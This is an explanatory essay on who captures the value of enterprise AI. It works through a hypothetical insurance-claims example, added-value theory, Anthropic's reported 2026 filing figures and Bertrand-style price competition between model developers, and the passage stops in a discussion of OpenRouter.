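# Who captures the value of enterprise AI: model developers or the companies that hold an organisation's context

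## The companies involved and what capturing value means

Enterprise AI is artificial intelligence that companies, public bodies and other organisations buy for their own work, such as answering customers, reviewing contracts or settling insurance claims. Most of it now runs on general-purpose models, which a fairly small number of developers train at great expense and sell to any buyer. These models have no information about a particular buyer's customers, contracts or habits, so somebody has to supply it. Using a model to produce finished work usually involves several companies, and economists, investors and the companies themselves disagree about who will end up with the profit.

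### The chain behind one product

A program that reads insurance claims and proposes payments, for example, first needs computing power. Nvidia designs the chips that most AI runs on, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and cloud companies put them in data centres and rent them out. Few firms can do any of this. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) puts Nvidia's 2023 share of the graphics processor market at 90%, and the three largest cloud companies' combined share of the world cloud market at 74%.

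Frontier model developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use that computing to train the most capable general models. They charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. Other developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Model development is much more crowded than chips or cloud. The OECD counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024.

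Application companies sell software for a particular kind of work, often built on a model they buy from a developer. In law, the start-up Harvey and the publisher Thomson Reuters both fine-tuned OpenAI models, which means they trained them further on their own legal data. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) treats fine-tuning as joint production, in which the developer contributes the model and sells the computing for the extra training, and the application company contributes data and expertise.

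A system of record is the software that holds an organisation's official data on a subject. Salesforce does this for customers, Workday for employees and SAP for operations. The vendors of these systems were established long before enterprise AI, and they now also sell agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps and use other software to do it. The customer is at the end of the chain and pays for all of it.

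Companies rarely have only one role in the chain. Microsoft rents out computing, trains models and sells office software with AI in it. According to *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026), Anthropic made 47% of its 2025 revenue through cloud companies' marketplaces. Cloud companies also sell Anthropic computing capacity and may develop models that compete with its own. It is therefore safer to ask what each role earns before asking what each company earns.

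### Enterprise context

Enterprise context is the information specific to one organisation that an AI system needs to do its work. Much of it is on file. An insurer, for example, has its policy wordings, years of past claims, photographs of damage, a list of who can approve payments of what size, and a manual for handling claims such as a flooded kitchen.

The rest is in people's heads. In *AI's trillion-dollar opportunity*, Ashu Garg gives examples from sales and support departments. Staff at one company always give health-care customers an extra 10% off because those customers take so long to buy. A vice-president approves a discount on a video call, and the customer database shows the final price but not who approved it or why. A support manager checks a customer's spending, open complaints and a worried chat thread in three separate programs, decides to escalate, and writes on the ticket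 only that it went to the third tier. At an insurer, the equivalent would be knowing that a particular garage's first estimate is always too high, or that managers quietly waive an inspection after a big storm. Garg, a venture investor at Foundation Capital, expects companies that record such decisions to own the most valuable asset.

*Validity Is What You Need*, a 2025 paper on AI agents in companies, argues that the hardest part of the chain is the last stretch between a general model and a user with specific needs, and that the companies working there are set apart by the information they can access. It adds that application designers have reason to use large models as little as possible, because every call costs money and the user cares only about the finished application. These arguments don't settle who gets paid, since plenty of difficult and necessary work is badly paid.

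### Value created and value captured

A product creates value when its benefit to the customer exceeds the cost of the resources that go into it. A company captures the part of that value it keeps as profit, which is the price it receives less its costs. The value created and the value captured can change largely independently.

In this hypothetical example, an insurer handles 1 million claims a year. An AI application drafts the decisions and saves the insurer $10 per claim, after the insurer's own costs of running it. The application company charges $3 per claim and pays $1 of that to a model developer, which spends $0.50 per claim on computing.

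| Participant | Gains or receives per claim | Pays to the next company | Keeps per claim | Keeps per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | $10.00 | $3.00 | $7.00 | $7m |
| Application company | $3.00 | $1.00 | $2.00 | $2m gross profit |
| Model developer | $1.00 | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.5m gross profit |
| Computing suppliers | $0.50 | – | $0.50 | $0.5m revenue |

The last column adds up to the full $10m saving, but its entries measure different things. Computing suppliers have to pay for chips, buildings and electricity out of their $0.5m, so the value created is somewhat below $10m. Gross profit is what remains after the direct cost of serving customers. Companies still have to pay for salaries, sales staff and research out of it, and the model developer also has to pay for training its next model, so a company with a healthy gross profit can easily lose money. The vendor of the insurer's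 claims database does not appear because the insurer pays for the database under an older contract and the AI application reads from it free of charge. The vendor may not tolerate this arrangement for long.

The insurer built none of the technology but keeps 70% of the benefit. It pays $3 a claim, though it would still come out ahead at $9. As Luis Garicano and Jesús Saa-Requejo write in *Three theses on AI value capture* (2026), "willingness to pay is not the price." The price depends on what other options the insurer has.

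### Added value

In their 1996 paper *Value-Based Business Strategy*, Adam Brandenburger and Harborne Stuart define a company's added value as the total value that everyone creates together, minus the total that the others could create without that company. Under certain conditions, added value is the most the company can capture.

If the total value is V with everyone taking part and W without one particular company, the rule is that this company can take at most V − W. If it took more, the others would have less than W left to share, and they would do better by dropping the company and making W among themselves. The main condition is that everyone is free to do so. Contracts and the cost of changing supplier can suspend the rule for years, so it limits what a company can take in the long run but is a poor guide to what it can take next quarter. Chatain (2026), in *Value capture theory*,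 still describes the framework as a common language into which other theories of value capture often translate.

To apply the rule to the insurer, suppose a competing application would save $9 a claim instead of $10, and would also pay $1 for its model. Its owner could cut the price almost to $1 and leave the insurer with nearly $8. The first application company has to match that, so it can charge no more than $2 and keep no more than $1. The total would fall by the same $1 if the first company disappeared. The first company would keep its $2m a year only until the contract came up for renewal.

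Added value should be worked out for a single firm, but people often work it out for a whole category. In *The Added-Value Theory of Business*, Brandenburger and Barry Nalebuff give the example of the glass in laptop screens. Laptops could not exist without strong, light glass, so the added value of glass as a category equals the value of the entire laptop business. But several firms make this glass, and a computer maker could easily replace any one of them, so each firm's added value is only pennies per machine. A model developer may be in the same position if models are close substitutes. The claims application cannot run without a model, but one developer's added value is only the value that would be lost if the application company switched to the next best model.

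In the glass example, if one maker's glass broke slightly less often, its added value would be the value of the whole laptop multiplied by the reduction in breakage, which is probably dollars per laptop. A small advantage is worth a lot when a failure ruins the entire product. A slightly better model, or slightly better information about the customer, may be valuable in the same way, but one has to check case by case.

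Added value is a ceiling on what a company can capture, and the companies' ceilings need not add up to the total. If the insurer could find no other application and the application company no other insurer, each would have an added value of $9 a claim (the $10 saving less $1 for the model). Their ceilings would add up to $18, twice what there is to divide, and bargaining would decide the split. Added value also depends on complements, products that make another product worth more. Brandenburger and Nalebuff trace much of Microsoft's added value to the existence of Intel's chips. Models and enterprise context are plausibly complements too, so a company that owns one would gain when the other becomes better or cheaper.

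*Up the Stack* (2026), by Arvind Narayanan and Akash Kapur, examines six capital-intensive industries, including railways, electricity and aviation, and finds that the builders rarely kept much of the value they created. Airlines, for example, typically earn net margins of 2–4%, while businesses of every kind benefit from cheap flights. The parallel with AI is debatable. The essay notes that Mihir Kshirsagar, a colleague at Princeton, blames regulation for the thin returns in railways, electricity and telecoms. If he is right, those industries are a weaker guide to AI, because no regulator sets the price of a token.

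Inventing a product does not guarantee profit from it either. EMI invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s, and its chief engineer won a Nobel prize in 1979. By 1980 the company needed rescuing because, according to Garicano and Saa-Requejo, it had spent all the revenue on staying ahead. Peterson draws on an older explanation by the economist David Teece, in which the firms that control what a new technology needs to reach the market, such as factories or distribution, may take the profit instead of the inventor. Such assets could include an insurer's records and working habits, the claims database, or the application company's sales force.

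### Three rival answers

One camp expects the value to go to whoever holds the context or puts AI to work. Garg backs start-ups that are part of the workflow and see each decision as staff make it. Garicano and Saa-Requejo stress the organisation itself. In their example of a tax authority hunting for fraud, current models can already find the suspicious files, but the work is held up because officials must justify every adverse decision in law and defend it on appeal. Javaid Sofi reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wants each company to build up its own context.

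A second camp expects the model developers to capture the value. Garicano and Saa-Requejo reject this view. Narayanan and Kapur argue that selling plain model use will earn little in the long run because the models are too alike, but they think developers will probably capture the value if they sell finished products and embed themselves in their customers' work, as they have begun to do. Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026), writing for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis in *AI Value Capture*, argue that value is already shifting towards the developers. Narayanan and Kapur attribute that firm's case to a shortage of computing power, which they expect to be temporary.

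Peterson shows how much the developers need such a shift. The paper works back from investors' valuations of OpenAI in March 2026 ($852 billion) and Anthropic in May ($965 billion) to the sales that would justify them. If customers worldwide spend $5 trillion on AI software and services in 2036, an illustrative figure, the two companies together would have to receive 55.8% of it, assuming investors require 15% a year and a quarter of revenue ends up as cash. With a 10% return and a 40% cash margin, the share falls to 14.7%. In the insurer's case, developers receive $1 of every $3 the customer spends. If that ratio held everywhere, OpenAI and Anthropic could not reach 55.8% even if they sold every model in the world, and they would need about 44% of all model sales to reach 14.7%. The application, one step up the chain, accounts for another $2 a claim.

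The last camp expects customers and computing suppliers to take most of the value. Garicano and Saa-Requejo also hold this view, describing model developers as caught between customers who can switch immediately and suppliers who each have a monopoly in their own layer. Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, is less sure about customers but agrees about suppliers. Gahntz builds four scenarios by varying how interchangeable models become and how much capital it takes to build a competitive one. Chip and computing providers win in all four. Application companies win where models are cheap and interchangeable. Only one scenario, with distinct models and very high entry costs, justifies the developers' current valuations. Gahntz gives the scenarios no probabilities, so they are mainly useful for showing which facts would change the answer.

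Anyone judging a real market can look for those facts by asking, in this order:

1. What does each company in the chain earn today, and after which costs?
2. Could the application company replace its model with another one, and what would it lose?
3. How much of the $10 saving comes from the insurer's own information?
4. Who can open or close access to that information, and who learns from its use?
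5. What would the insurer give up by leaving a system that has built up a memory of its work?
6. What happened to application companies that built on earlier software platforms?
7. What did researchers measure when the owners of platforms began to compete with the companies building on them?
8. Will the model developer sell the claims application itself, and try to collect the whole $3?

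## Reading the accounts to see who earns what

The insurer's table listed what each company charged and spent on one claim. Real companies don't publish such a table, so an outsider has to piece the figures together from filed accounts, press reports and announcements. Companies also use the word "revenue" for several different things.

Anthropic is a good company to practise on because it has just had to publish its accounts. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated October 26, is the document a company must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. An amendment on November 2 added third-quarter figures, and *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated November 17, set a price range of $70 to $78 a share. The shares now trade on Nasdaq under the symbol ANT. Constantin's *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record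 Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that the company sold them at $83 and that they opened at $111.50 on November 19, briefly valuing Anthropic at more than $2 trillion. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) put the proceeds at a record $81.3 billion. Those prices reflect what investors expect Anthropic to earn in future, while the accounts show what it earns now.

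### Anthropic's revenue and operating profit

Recognised revenue is what a company has earned by delivering a service during a period, regardless of when the customer pays. Anthropic recognised $4.59 billion in 2025 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The quarterly figures below come from *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra, and from Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026). The first-quarter costs and profits are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures. The adjusted profits for the second and third quarters are the company's stated margins multiplied by its revenue.

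| 2026 | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.73bn | $11.56bn | $16.96bn |
| Computing and infrastructure cost | about $3.4bn | $5.6bn | $9.9bn |
| Revenue per $1 of computing cost | about $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Operating profit or loss | –$1.67bn | $0.97bn | –$0.57bn |
| Adjusted operating profit or loss | about –$0.6bn | about $2.2bn | about $2.5bn |

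Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. That saving for customers is small next to $17 billion, but it is one of the few transfers of value from a model developer to its buyers that are visible in the accounts.

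Anthropic attributed its third-quarter operating loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under multi-year contracts, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

Adjusted operating profit leaves out those donation charges and the shares Anthropic gives its staff as pay. On that basis, the company made about 15% on its third-quarter revenue, down from 19%. The adjusted profit is about $3.1 billion better than the reported loss. Donation matching accounts for $2.0 billion of the difference, and the other $1.1 billion or so is presumably share-based pay. An investor should probably count share-based pay as an expense, because staff would want more cash without it and issuing new shares dilutes existing shareholders. The donation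 charge is easier to ignore, provided it doesn't come back every year.

The net loss is far larger and much less useful. Anthropic lost $104.0 billion in nine months, although its operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash. Of that loss, $94.3 billion came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. Convertible notes are loans that turn into shares. When the shares become more valuable, the company owes its lenders something worth more, and accountants record the increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, adds that the notes have in effect already converted. The same effect explains $34 billion of the $42 billion that Anthropic lost in 2025, according to Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*.

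### Run-rate revenue

News reports usually quote a run-rate, which scales up a short period of recent sales to a full year. According to Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage sales by 13, multiplies monthly subscription income by 12, and adds the two.

A run-rate can be far from what a company has earned. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) gives a run-rate of $65 billion at the end of July and second-quarter revenue of just over $11.5 billion, which would come to about $46 billion over four such quarters. Both figures can be correct because the run-rate is based on July, while the quarter covers April to June, when sales were growing very quickly. A run-rate becomes misleading when it is labelled as revenue. Sacra estimates a run-rate of $80 billion at the end of October,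 but the top of its profile lists $80 billion under "Revenue" and "2026". Anthropic would need to recognise almost $47 billion in the fourth quarter alone to reach that total.

Suppose the application company in the insurance example starts work on December 1 and bills $0.25m for the month. Its run-rate is $3m and its revenue for the year is $0.25m. If a storm doubles claims that December, the run-rate becomes $6m, though nobody expects a storm every month.

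### Sales through cloud companies

Anthropic sells part of its output through cloud marketplaces, which collect the customer's money and keep a fee. The share of its revenue that came through them rose from 11% in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, according to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, which draws on a confidential filing that Reuters obtained. It was 48% in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Reuters calculated that Amazon and Google kept about $351 million of the $2.16 billion in sales they handled in 2025, or 16 cents in the dollar.

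When a customer buys through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the whole payment as revenue and records the cloud company's fee as a cost of sales, marketing and partners. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that OpenAI treats Microsoft as the seller when a customer buys through Microsoft's cloud, and counts only its own share, about 20 cents of each dollar. A dollar spent on tokens through a cloud company could therefore add $1 to Anthropic's revenue or 20 cents to OpenAI's.

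Under accounting rules, whether a company counts the full value of a sale or only its own share depends on who controls the service and is responsible to the customer for it. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, says in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) that two companies with the same business can reach different conclusions. OpenAI has told investors that Anthropic's method inflates its revenue by billions. A person familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that counting only its own share would cut the total by 6–10%. That is plausible, because if cloud providers bring in 48% of revenue and keep 16% of what they bring in, their fees come to about 7.7% of the total, or $5 billion on a run-rate of $65 billion. OpenAI is therefore right that the difference runs into billions, but it explains only a fifth of the revenue gap between the two companies.

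In the insurance example, the application company bought the model directly from its developer. If it buys through a cloud marketplace that keeps $0.16 of each dollar, the developer still spends $0.50 on computing, so it keeps $0.34 per claim instead of $0.50. The developer's gross profit falls by almost a third, but its revenue under Anthropic's method is still $1m.

Published figures split Anthropic's revenue into usage and subscriptions, but don't separate out direct model access (the API, through which other software calls the model) or cloud resale. Usage brought in $26.3 billion, or 79%, in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions brought in $6.9 billion, or 21%. In 2025 the figures were about $3.8 billion and $789 million, according to 金融界's *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌* (2026). Cloud resale is a sales channel, so it overlaps with both categories. Anthropic's enterprise plan charges for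 each seat and then bills the staff's usage at API rates, so usage revenue probably mixes tokens sold to application companies with tokens that customers consume inside Anthropic's own products. Separating those two would be the most useful split for judging whether developers or application companies capture the value.

### Counting the same dollar twice

Market-size estimates often add up the revenue of every company in a chain. For the insurer, that gives $3m for the application company, $1m for the model developer and $0.5m for the computing suppliers, a total of $4.5m. But the insurer paid only $3m, and the other $1.5m is the same money counted again as it passes from one company to the next. Counting what each company receives minus what it pays to the next one avoids this. With the marketplace fee included, the application company keeps $2m, the developer $0.34m, the cloud marketplace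 $0.16m and the computing suppliers $0.5m, which adds up to $3m.

The error is larger with real companies. Adding Anthropic's third-quarter revenue to its suppliers' revenue from Anthropic gives about $26.8 billion, but Anthropic's customers bought only $17.0 billion of service. If some of those customers are application companies, their own sales include part of the same money a third time.

Suppliers can also invest in a company that then buys from them. Amazon has invested $18 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036. Google can also tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, describes notes that cover Anthropic's chip rent, with interest that is added to the debt instead of paid in cash. At 9%, such a debt doubles in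 about eight years. The suppliers' revenue is real, since Anthropic uses the computers, but it matters whether customers or investors pay for them. In the first nine months of 2025, Anthropic spent $4.4 billion on computing and earned $2.5 billion, so investors must have covered the difference. A year later it spent $18.8 billion and earned $33.2 billion, so customers could have covered the whole bill.

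### Computing costs and gross margin

Anthropic publishes the ratio of its revenue to its spending on computing and infrastructure, which it calls compute efficiency. The ratio was below 0.7 at the end of 2025, reached 2.08 in the second quarter of 2026 and fell to 1.72 in the third. At 1.72, this spending equals 58 cents per dollar of revenue, which leaves 42%. The second-quarter ratio leaves 52%. These percentages are not necessarily gross margins.

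But gross margin subtracts only the cost of serving customers, and Anthropic's computing bill also covers research and the training of future models. If half of the third quarter's computing bill went on serving customers, the margin after computing would be 71% instead of 42%. Other direct costs, such as customer support, would lower it, as would the cloud companies' fees if an analyst included them. Before the filing, PitchBook (2026) had used data on computing to estimate a second-quarter gross margin of about 44%. That now looks low, unless it also deducts some of those other costs. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* gives a far higher figure in its headline. Comparing these margins requires knowing which costs each one deducts.

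The difference matters for valuation. PitchBook calculated that Anthropic's earlier valuation of $965 billion required gross margins of 40–50% and revenue of $345–450 billion in 2030. With a margin below 35%, it estimated that fair value would be 70–81% lower.

Whether to count the cost of training depends on the question. Leaving it out shows whether an extra sale makes money, which a developer needs to know when it sets a price. Treating training as an investment also makes some sense, because a company pays for it once and can then sell the model many times, but this argument is weaker when models age quickly. Azhar's *Anthropic’s S-1 in charts* (2026) notes that models no more than six months old bring in over 80% of Anthropic's revenue. If a developer has to replace its models twice a year to keep its sales, training is closer to a running cost.

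### Subscriptions sold below cost

Flat fees cause a related problem, because a developer can lose money on heavy users. Anthropic's most expensive individual plan costs $200 a month. According to Sacra, the usage-based price of its Opus 5.5 model is $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. At those prices, a heavy user who used 100 million input tokens and 10 million output tokens in a month would pay $600. If computing costs half the list price, as in the insurance example, serving that user on the $200 plan costs Anthropic $300, a loss of $100.

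This is only an illustration. Anthropic charges less for input that it can reuse, plans have usage limits, and many subscribers probably use far less than they pay for. A company might also accept a loss on individuals in order to win their employers. But the split of 79% usage and 21% subscriptions covers only revenue, and subscribers may well account for more or less than 21% of the computing. Until a company reports the cost of each revenue line, growth in subscriptions is weak evidence of profit. It is also a poor guide to the price an application company would have to match in the long run, because a developer can raise a flat fee or tighten its limits.

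### Large customers and fixed commitments

In the twelve months to September 30, more than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic, up from 950 a year earlier. More than 1,900 of them spent over $1 million, and about 250 spent over $10 million. Together the 11,900 paid $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue, an average of about $2.2 million each. Some 40 million smaller customers paid the remaining 26%, an average of roughly $230 each.

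The five largest customers brought in about 25% of revenue over the nine months. Their share was 21% in the third quarter, so it must have been close to 29% in the first half if the same five led throughout. In 2025, two customers each accounted for 12%. Dependence on a few buyers is therefore falling, and Azhar doesn't consider it a major issue, but I still expect it to affect prices. The five spent an average of about $1.7 billion each in nine months, and a buyer of that size can demand a discount or pay its own engineers to make switching easier.

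Net revenue retention compares what a group of customers spends now with what the same group spent a year earlier. Anthropic reported about 900%, meaning that last year's customers now spend about nine times as much. Retention can be this high even when customers are moving much of their work to competitors. If a customer's use of AI grew eighteen-fold in a year and it gave half of the work to a competitor, its spending with Anthropic would still be nine times higher. Most of Anthropic's large customers have no long-term contract, so they can cut their spending at any time. Anthropic also estimates that 5–7% of its revenue came from customers who were breaking its usage policy or commercial terms, which makes that revenue less secure than it looks.

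Anthropic's own obligations are much firmer. As of the November 2 amendment, it had agreed to purchases and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About half falls due before 2031 and most of the rest between 2031 and 2045. Some of it can be cancelled. Tully counted seven contracts worth $630 billion in the October filing, of which 70%, or about $441 billion, was non-cancellable. The November figure also includes short-term commitments and leases that have not yet started, so the difference between the two totals shouldn't be read as a one-week increase.

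Anthropic has $69.8 billion of payments falling due in the twelve months after September. Four quarters of revenue at the third quarter's level would total $67.8 billion, so revenue has to grow just to match those payments. Customers had contractually committed to only $13.8 billion of future purchases. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) draws the same contrast between fixed costs and customers who are free to leave. Anthropic does have $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, even before the share sale. Unlike its suppliers, though, it has no contract for most of its share of the value.

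### OpenAI and the figures by layer

OpenAI has published much less. It said it was on track for more than $40 billion of annualised revenue when Anthropic's figure was above $65 billion. Counting only Anthropic's own share of cloud sales would reduce the $65 billion to between $58 billion and $61 billion. Both companies' figures are run-rates, reported without costs. PitchBook reports that OpenAI has also filed a confidential S-1, which should eventually allow a proper comparison. Sacra describes Anthropic as focused on enterprises and says OpenAI has the largest direct consumer audience in AI, at over a billion weekly users, so enterprise customers may account for a smaller share of OpenAI's revenue.

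The table shows which layers the two developers' figures cover. US rules require an audit of the annual accounts in an S-1, but Anthropic's 2026 interim accounts are unaudited.

| Layer | Company and period | Revenue | Profit or margin | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing suppliers | Anthropic's suppliers, third quarter of 2026 | about $9.9bn from Anthropic | not shown in a buyer's accounts | Company-stated, unaudited |
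| Cloud marketplaces | Amazon and Google, 2025 | about $0.35bn in fees on Anthropic's sales | 16% of sales, before their own costs | Press-reported, calculated by Reuters |
| Model developers | Anthropic, 2025 | $4.59bn | operating loss of over $8bn | Audited annual accounts |
| Model developers | Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $16.96bn | operating margin –3%, adjusted 15% | Company-stated, unaudited |
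| Model developers | Anthropic, end of October 2026 | $80bn run-rate | none given | Estimate by Sacra |
| Model developers | OpenAI, summer of 2026 | over $40bn run-rate | none given | Company-stated, reported by Axios |

An analyst needs suppliers' own accounts to see how much of their revenue they keep as profit. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, puts Anthropic's commitments to Amazon, Google and Microsoft at $269 billion or more. All three also resell its models, so they can earn from the same customer twice, once by renting out computing capacity and once by selling the models.

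### Application companies and systems of record

Start-ups that sell applications, such as Harvey in law, Sierra in customer service and Glean in workplace search, do not have to publish accounts until they offer shares to the public. They usually announce annual recurring revenue, a measure similar to the run-rate. Before comparing companies' figures, a buyer or investor should ask whether each one includes signed contracts that have not started, trials that the customer can cancel, or one-off installation fees.

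The next figure to find is the model bill. In the insurance example, the application company receives $3 per claim and pays $1 for the model, so its gross margin is 67%. If the insurer paid the model developer directly and paid the application company the other $2, the application company's revenue would fall by a third and its gross margin would rise towards 100%, though nobody would be better or worse off. A company will also report a higher gross margin if it counts the salaries of engineers who adapt the product to each client as research rather than as a cost of serving the client. Gross profit in dollars, after subtracting the model bill and the cost of those engineers, is harder to distort than revenue or margin.

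Large vendors such as Microsoft, Salesforce and ServiceNow publish audited accounts, but no accounting rule defines AI revenue. Suppose the insurer's database vendor charges $2m a year and, at renewal, relabels $0.4m of that as an AI feature. The vendor's AI revenue rises from zero to $0.4m, but the insurer still pays $2m. Growth in total revenue is therefore the better test. If AI revenue rises quickly while total revenue grows no faster than before, the vendor may be defending old income instead of capturing new value. Keeping that income might still be worth something if the customer would otherwise have left.

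Revenue and profit can also mislead in two other ways. If Microsoft is the seller of OpenAI's models on its cloud, it should count the customer's whole payment as revenue, while Amazon should count only its fee on a sale of Anthropic's models, so the same activity looks much bigger at Microsoft. A vendor can also profit from owning part of a model developer. Sacra values Salesforce's stake in Anthropic at about $5 billion. A gain on that stake would raise Salesforce's profit, but it would be evidence that model developers capture value, not that Salesforce profits from holding customer records.

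### Profit during a computing shortage

In its third quarter, Anthropic paid a premium for $5.0 billion of short-term computing, about half of its computing bill, because capacity was scarce. If multi-year contracts would have cost 30% less, an assumption for illustration, the shortage moved $1.5 billion from Anthropic to its suppliers and lowered its adjusted margin from about 24% to 15%. Narayanan and Kapur expect the shortage to pass, and Anthropic says that dedicated data centres will let it replace the expensive capacity with cheaper long-term supply.

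Fast growth distorts the accounts in both directions. A developer pays now to train models that will earn money later, so today's profit may understate how well the business works. But much of the $895.4 billion has yet to appear as an expense, and any slowdown would leave Anthropic paying for capacity without the sales to match. The accounts show that customers now pay far more for Anthropic's models than the computing behind them costs, which was not true in 2025, but they can't show that this will last, because they cover a period when revenue more than tripled in two quarters.

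Cheaper computing would not necessarily raise Anthropic's profit either. Its competitors would save too, and any of them could pass the saving on to customers. Anthropic gave up about $600 million to lower prices and discounts in a quarter when computing was scarce and expensive. How much more it would have to give up once computing is plentiful depends mainly on how easily its customers can switch models.

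## Testing how easily one model replaces another

Joseph Bertrand, a French mathematician, described the extreme case of easy switching in 1883. In his model, two firms sell the same product, either could serve the whole market, and customers buy from whichever charges less. Suppose two developers' models handle the insurer's claims equally well and each cost $0.50 in computing per claim. If the first developer charges $1, the second can take all the business at $0.99, and the first can win it back at $0.98. The undercutting stops at $0.50, because any lower price loses money on every claim. Economists call this result the Bertrand paradox because two competitors are enough to eliminate the profit a single seller would have made.

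The $0.50 is only the cost of handling one more claim. Both developers paid for training before the first sale and can't get that money back by turning a customer away, so training costs don't stop the price from falling to $0.50. Two equal developers would cover their computing bills but have no money left to train the next model.

### What a better model can charge

A developer with a better model can charge more, up to the rival's cost plus the extra value its model gives the customer. Suppose the nearest rival can sell at $0.50 per claim but saves the insurer $0.20 less. The leader's price cannot exceed $0.70. At $0.75, the application company could switch to the rival, take $0.20 off the insurer's bill to make up for the poorer results, and still keep an extra $0.05 per claim.

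The leader has been charging $1 a claim, so its price falls by 30% and its gross profit falls by 60%, from $0.50 a claim to $0.20. This assumes that the rival will lower its price to its own cost to win the business. If the rival sells at $0.80 instead, the leader can stay at $1, so a buyer who never asks for a competing offer may not get the lower price.

The other $0.30 goes to either the application company or the insurer. The current contract fixes the insurer's price at $3, so the application company keeps the $0.30 until renewal. After that, who keeps it depends on the competing application, which saves the insurer $9 a claim instead of $10.

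| Situation | Insurer pays | Insurer keeps | Application company keeps | Model developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current contract, model costs $1 | $3.00 | $7.00 | $2.00 | $0.50 |
| Current contract, model costs $0.70 | $3.00 | $7.00 | $2.30 | $0.20 |
| Renewal, both applications pay $1 for a model | $2.00 | $8.00 | $1.00 | $0.50 |
| Renewal, both pay $0.70 | $1.70 | $8.30 | $1.00 | $0.20 |
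| Renewal, only the first pays $0.70 | $2.00 | $8.00 | $1.30 | $0.20 |

If both applications can buy the cheaper model, competition between them passes the whole $0.30 to the insurer. If only the first can, perhaps because its competitor has signed a long contract at the old price, the company selling the first application keeps the $0.30. An insurer that pays the model bill itself gets the saving directly. Cheaper models therefore help application companies as a group only where those companies face little competition.

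### The case that models are a commodity

Narayanan and Kapur argued in July 2026 that model use meets Bertrand's conditions unusually well. At least three developers (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) have stayed at the frontier with models that perform alike, and customers can see how alike they are from hundreds of public benchmarks. Apple avoids such comparisons by not competing on measurable features such as processor speed. The developers also spend similar amounts to produce a token of a given quality, because new methods spread quickly. Each can serve the whole market from anywhere, so none has captive local customers as railways did. Developers can change prices at any time, and competition from cheaper models makes it hard for the leaders to keep prices high by tacit agreement. Routing software also lets a program change supplier with little work.

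They don't think higher sales can make up for thin margins. At a net margin of 5%, recovering the $4–8 trillion that the industry may invest in infrastructure over five years would take $16–32 trillion of revenue a year, and the upper figure is about a quarter of world output. Their forecast is for when larger training runs stop producing better models, so high profits in 2026 don't refute it. They accept that sellers often escape the paradox in practice, and they note that Bertrand's model leaves out switching costs.

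Garicano and Saa-Requejo reached a similar conclusion in May, but they put more weight on the developers' suppliers. Friends keep people on a social network, but nothing similar ties a program to the model it exchanges text with. The customer also usually keeps its fine-tuning data. Developers, meanwhile, depend on a few suppliers of chips and manufacturing capacity. AI chips used 9% of the output of TSMC's N3 production process in 2025, and the essay cites a forecast of 60% for 2026 and 90% for 2027. Nvidia and the large cloud companies already hold multi-year contracts for that capacity, which a newcomer could not quickly match.

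Open-weight models also limit what the leading developers can charge, because customers can switch to them if all the leaders raise prices. Garicano and Saa-Requejo compare MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese open-weight model that cost $1.15 per million output tokens, with Claude Opus 4.6 at $25. The price gap is weaker evidence for this limit than it seems, because customers were still paying $25. If the same ratio applied to the insurer's $1 model bill, the open model would handle a claim for less than 5 cents, and the leading developer could keep charging $1 only if its model saved the insurer at least 95 cents more. Either many customers did get that much more from the better model, or switching was harder than changing a configuration.

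### How buyers respond to price

Most of the public evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where a program can reach hundreds of models and switch between them by editing one line of code. Nagle and Yue (2025) put its share of the market for running models at just under 1%. Its customers are mostly application developers who want to be able to switch, and they don't include large companies with negotiated contracts. If models are hard to swap there, they are probably harder to swap at a large company such as an insurer.

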